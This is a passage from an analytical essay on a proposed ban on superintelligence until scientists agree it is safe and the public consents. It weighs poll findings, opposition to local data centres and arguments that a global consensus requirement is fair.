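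It could even lengthen the delay that pessimistic experts cause. People who rely on scientists for their opinion of superintelligence will probably not support it while scientists are divided. Many of the Americans who told the Future of Life Institute's pollsters that nobody should build it before scientists agreed might change their minds once scientists agreed, but others might take longer. The advocacy groups that some of the donors support could also keep publicising the remaining dissenters, though the companies would no doubt publicise the majority.

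But many people would withhold consent for reasons that have little to do with philanthropists. According to Tegmark, some signatories feared that superintelligence would leave workers dependent on handouts, while faith leaders considered it an affront to human dignity. Proof that a system was controllable would not satisfy either group. Landes reports that American communities passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Votes cast for those reasons do not result from voters being misled about extinction.

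A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, and listed fire, the printing press and the car among those that had caused alarm. None of them had to meet the conditions, so their history cannot show how long meeting them would have taken. But the comment identifies a real risk. People often become comfortable with a technology by using it, and nobody could use a superintelligence while the ban was in force.

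Supporters of the second condition defend it as fair. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a British peer who supports both conditions, likewise wants governments to seek international agreement because the possible consequences are worldwide. On this view, asking people's permission would be worth a long delay even if every expert were unbiased.

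If legislators wanted the public to correct pessimistic experts, they would have to let strong public support lift the ban even when a minority of scientists objected. That would remove the donors' supposed veto, along with the veto of any scientists who had found a real danger that the public did not yet understand.
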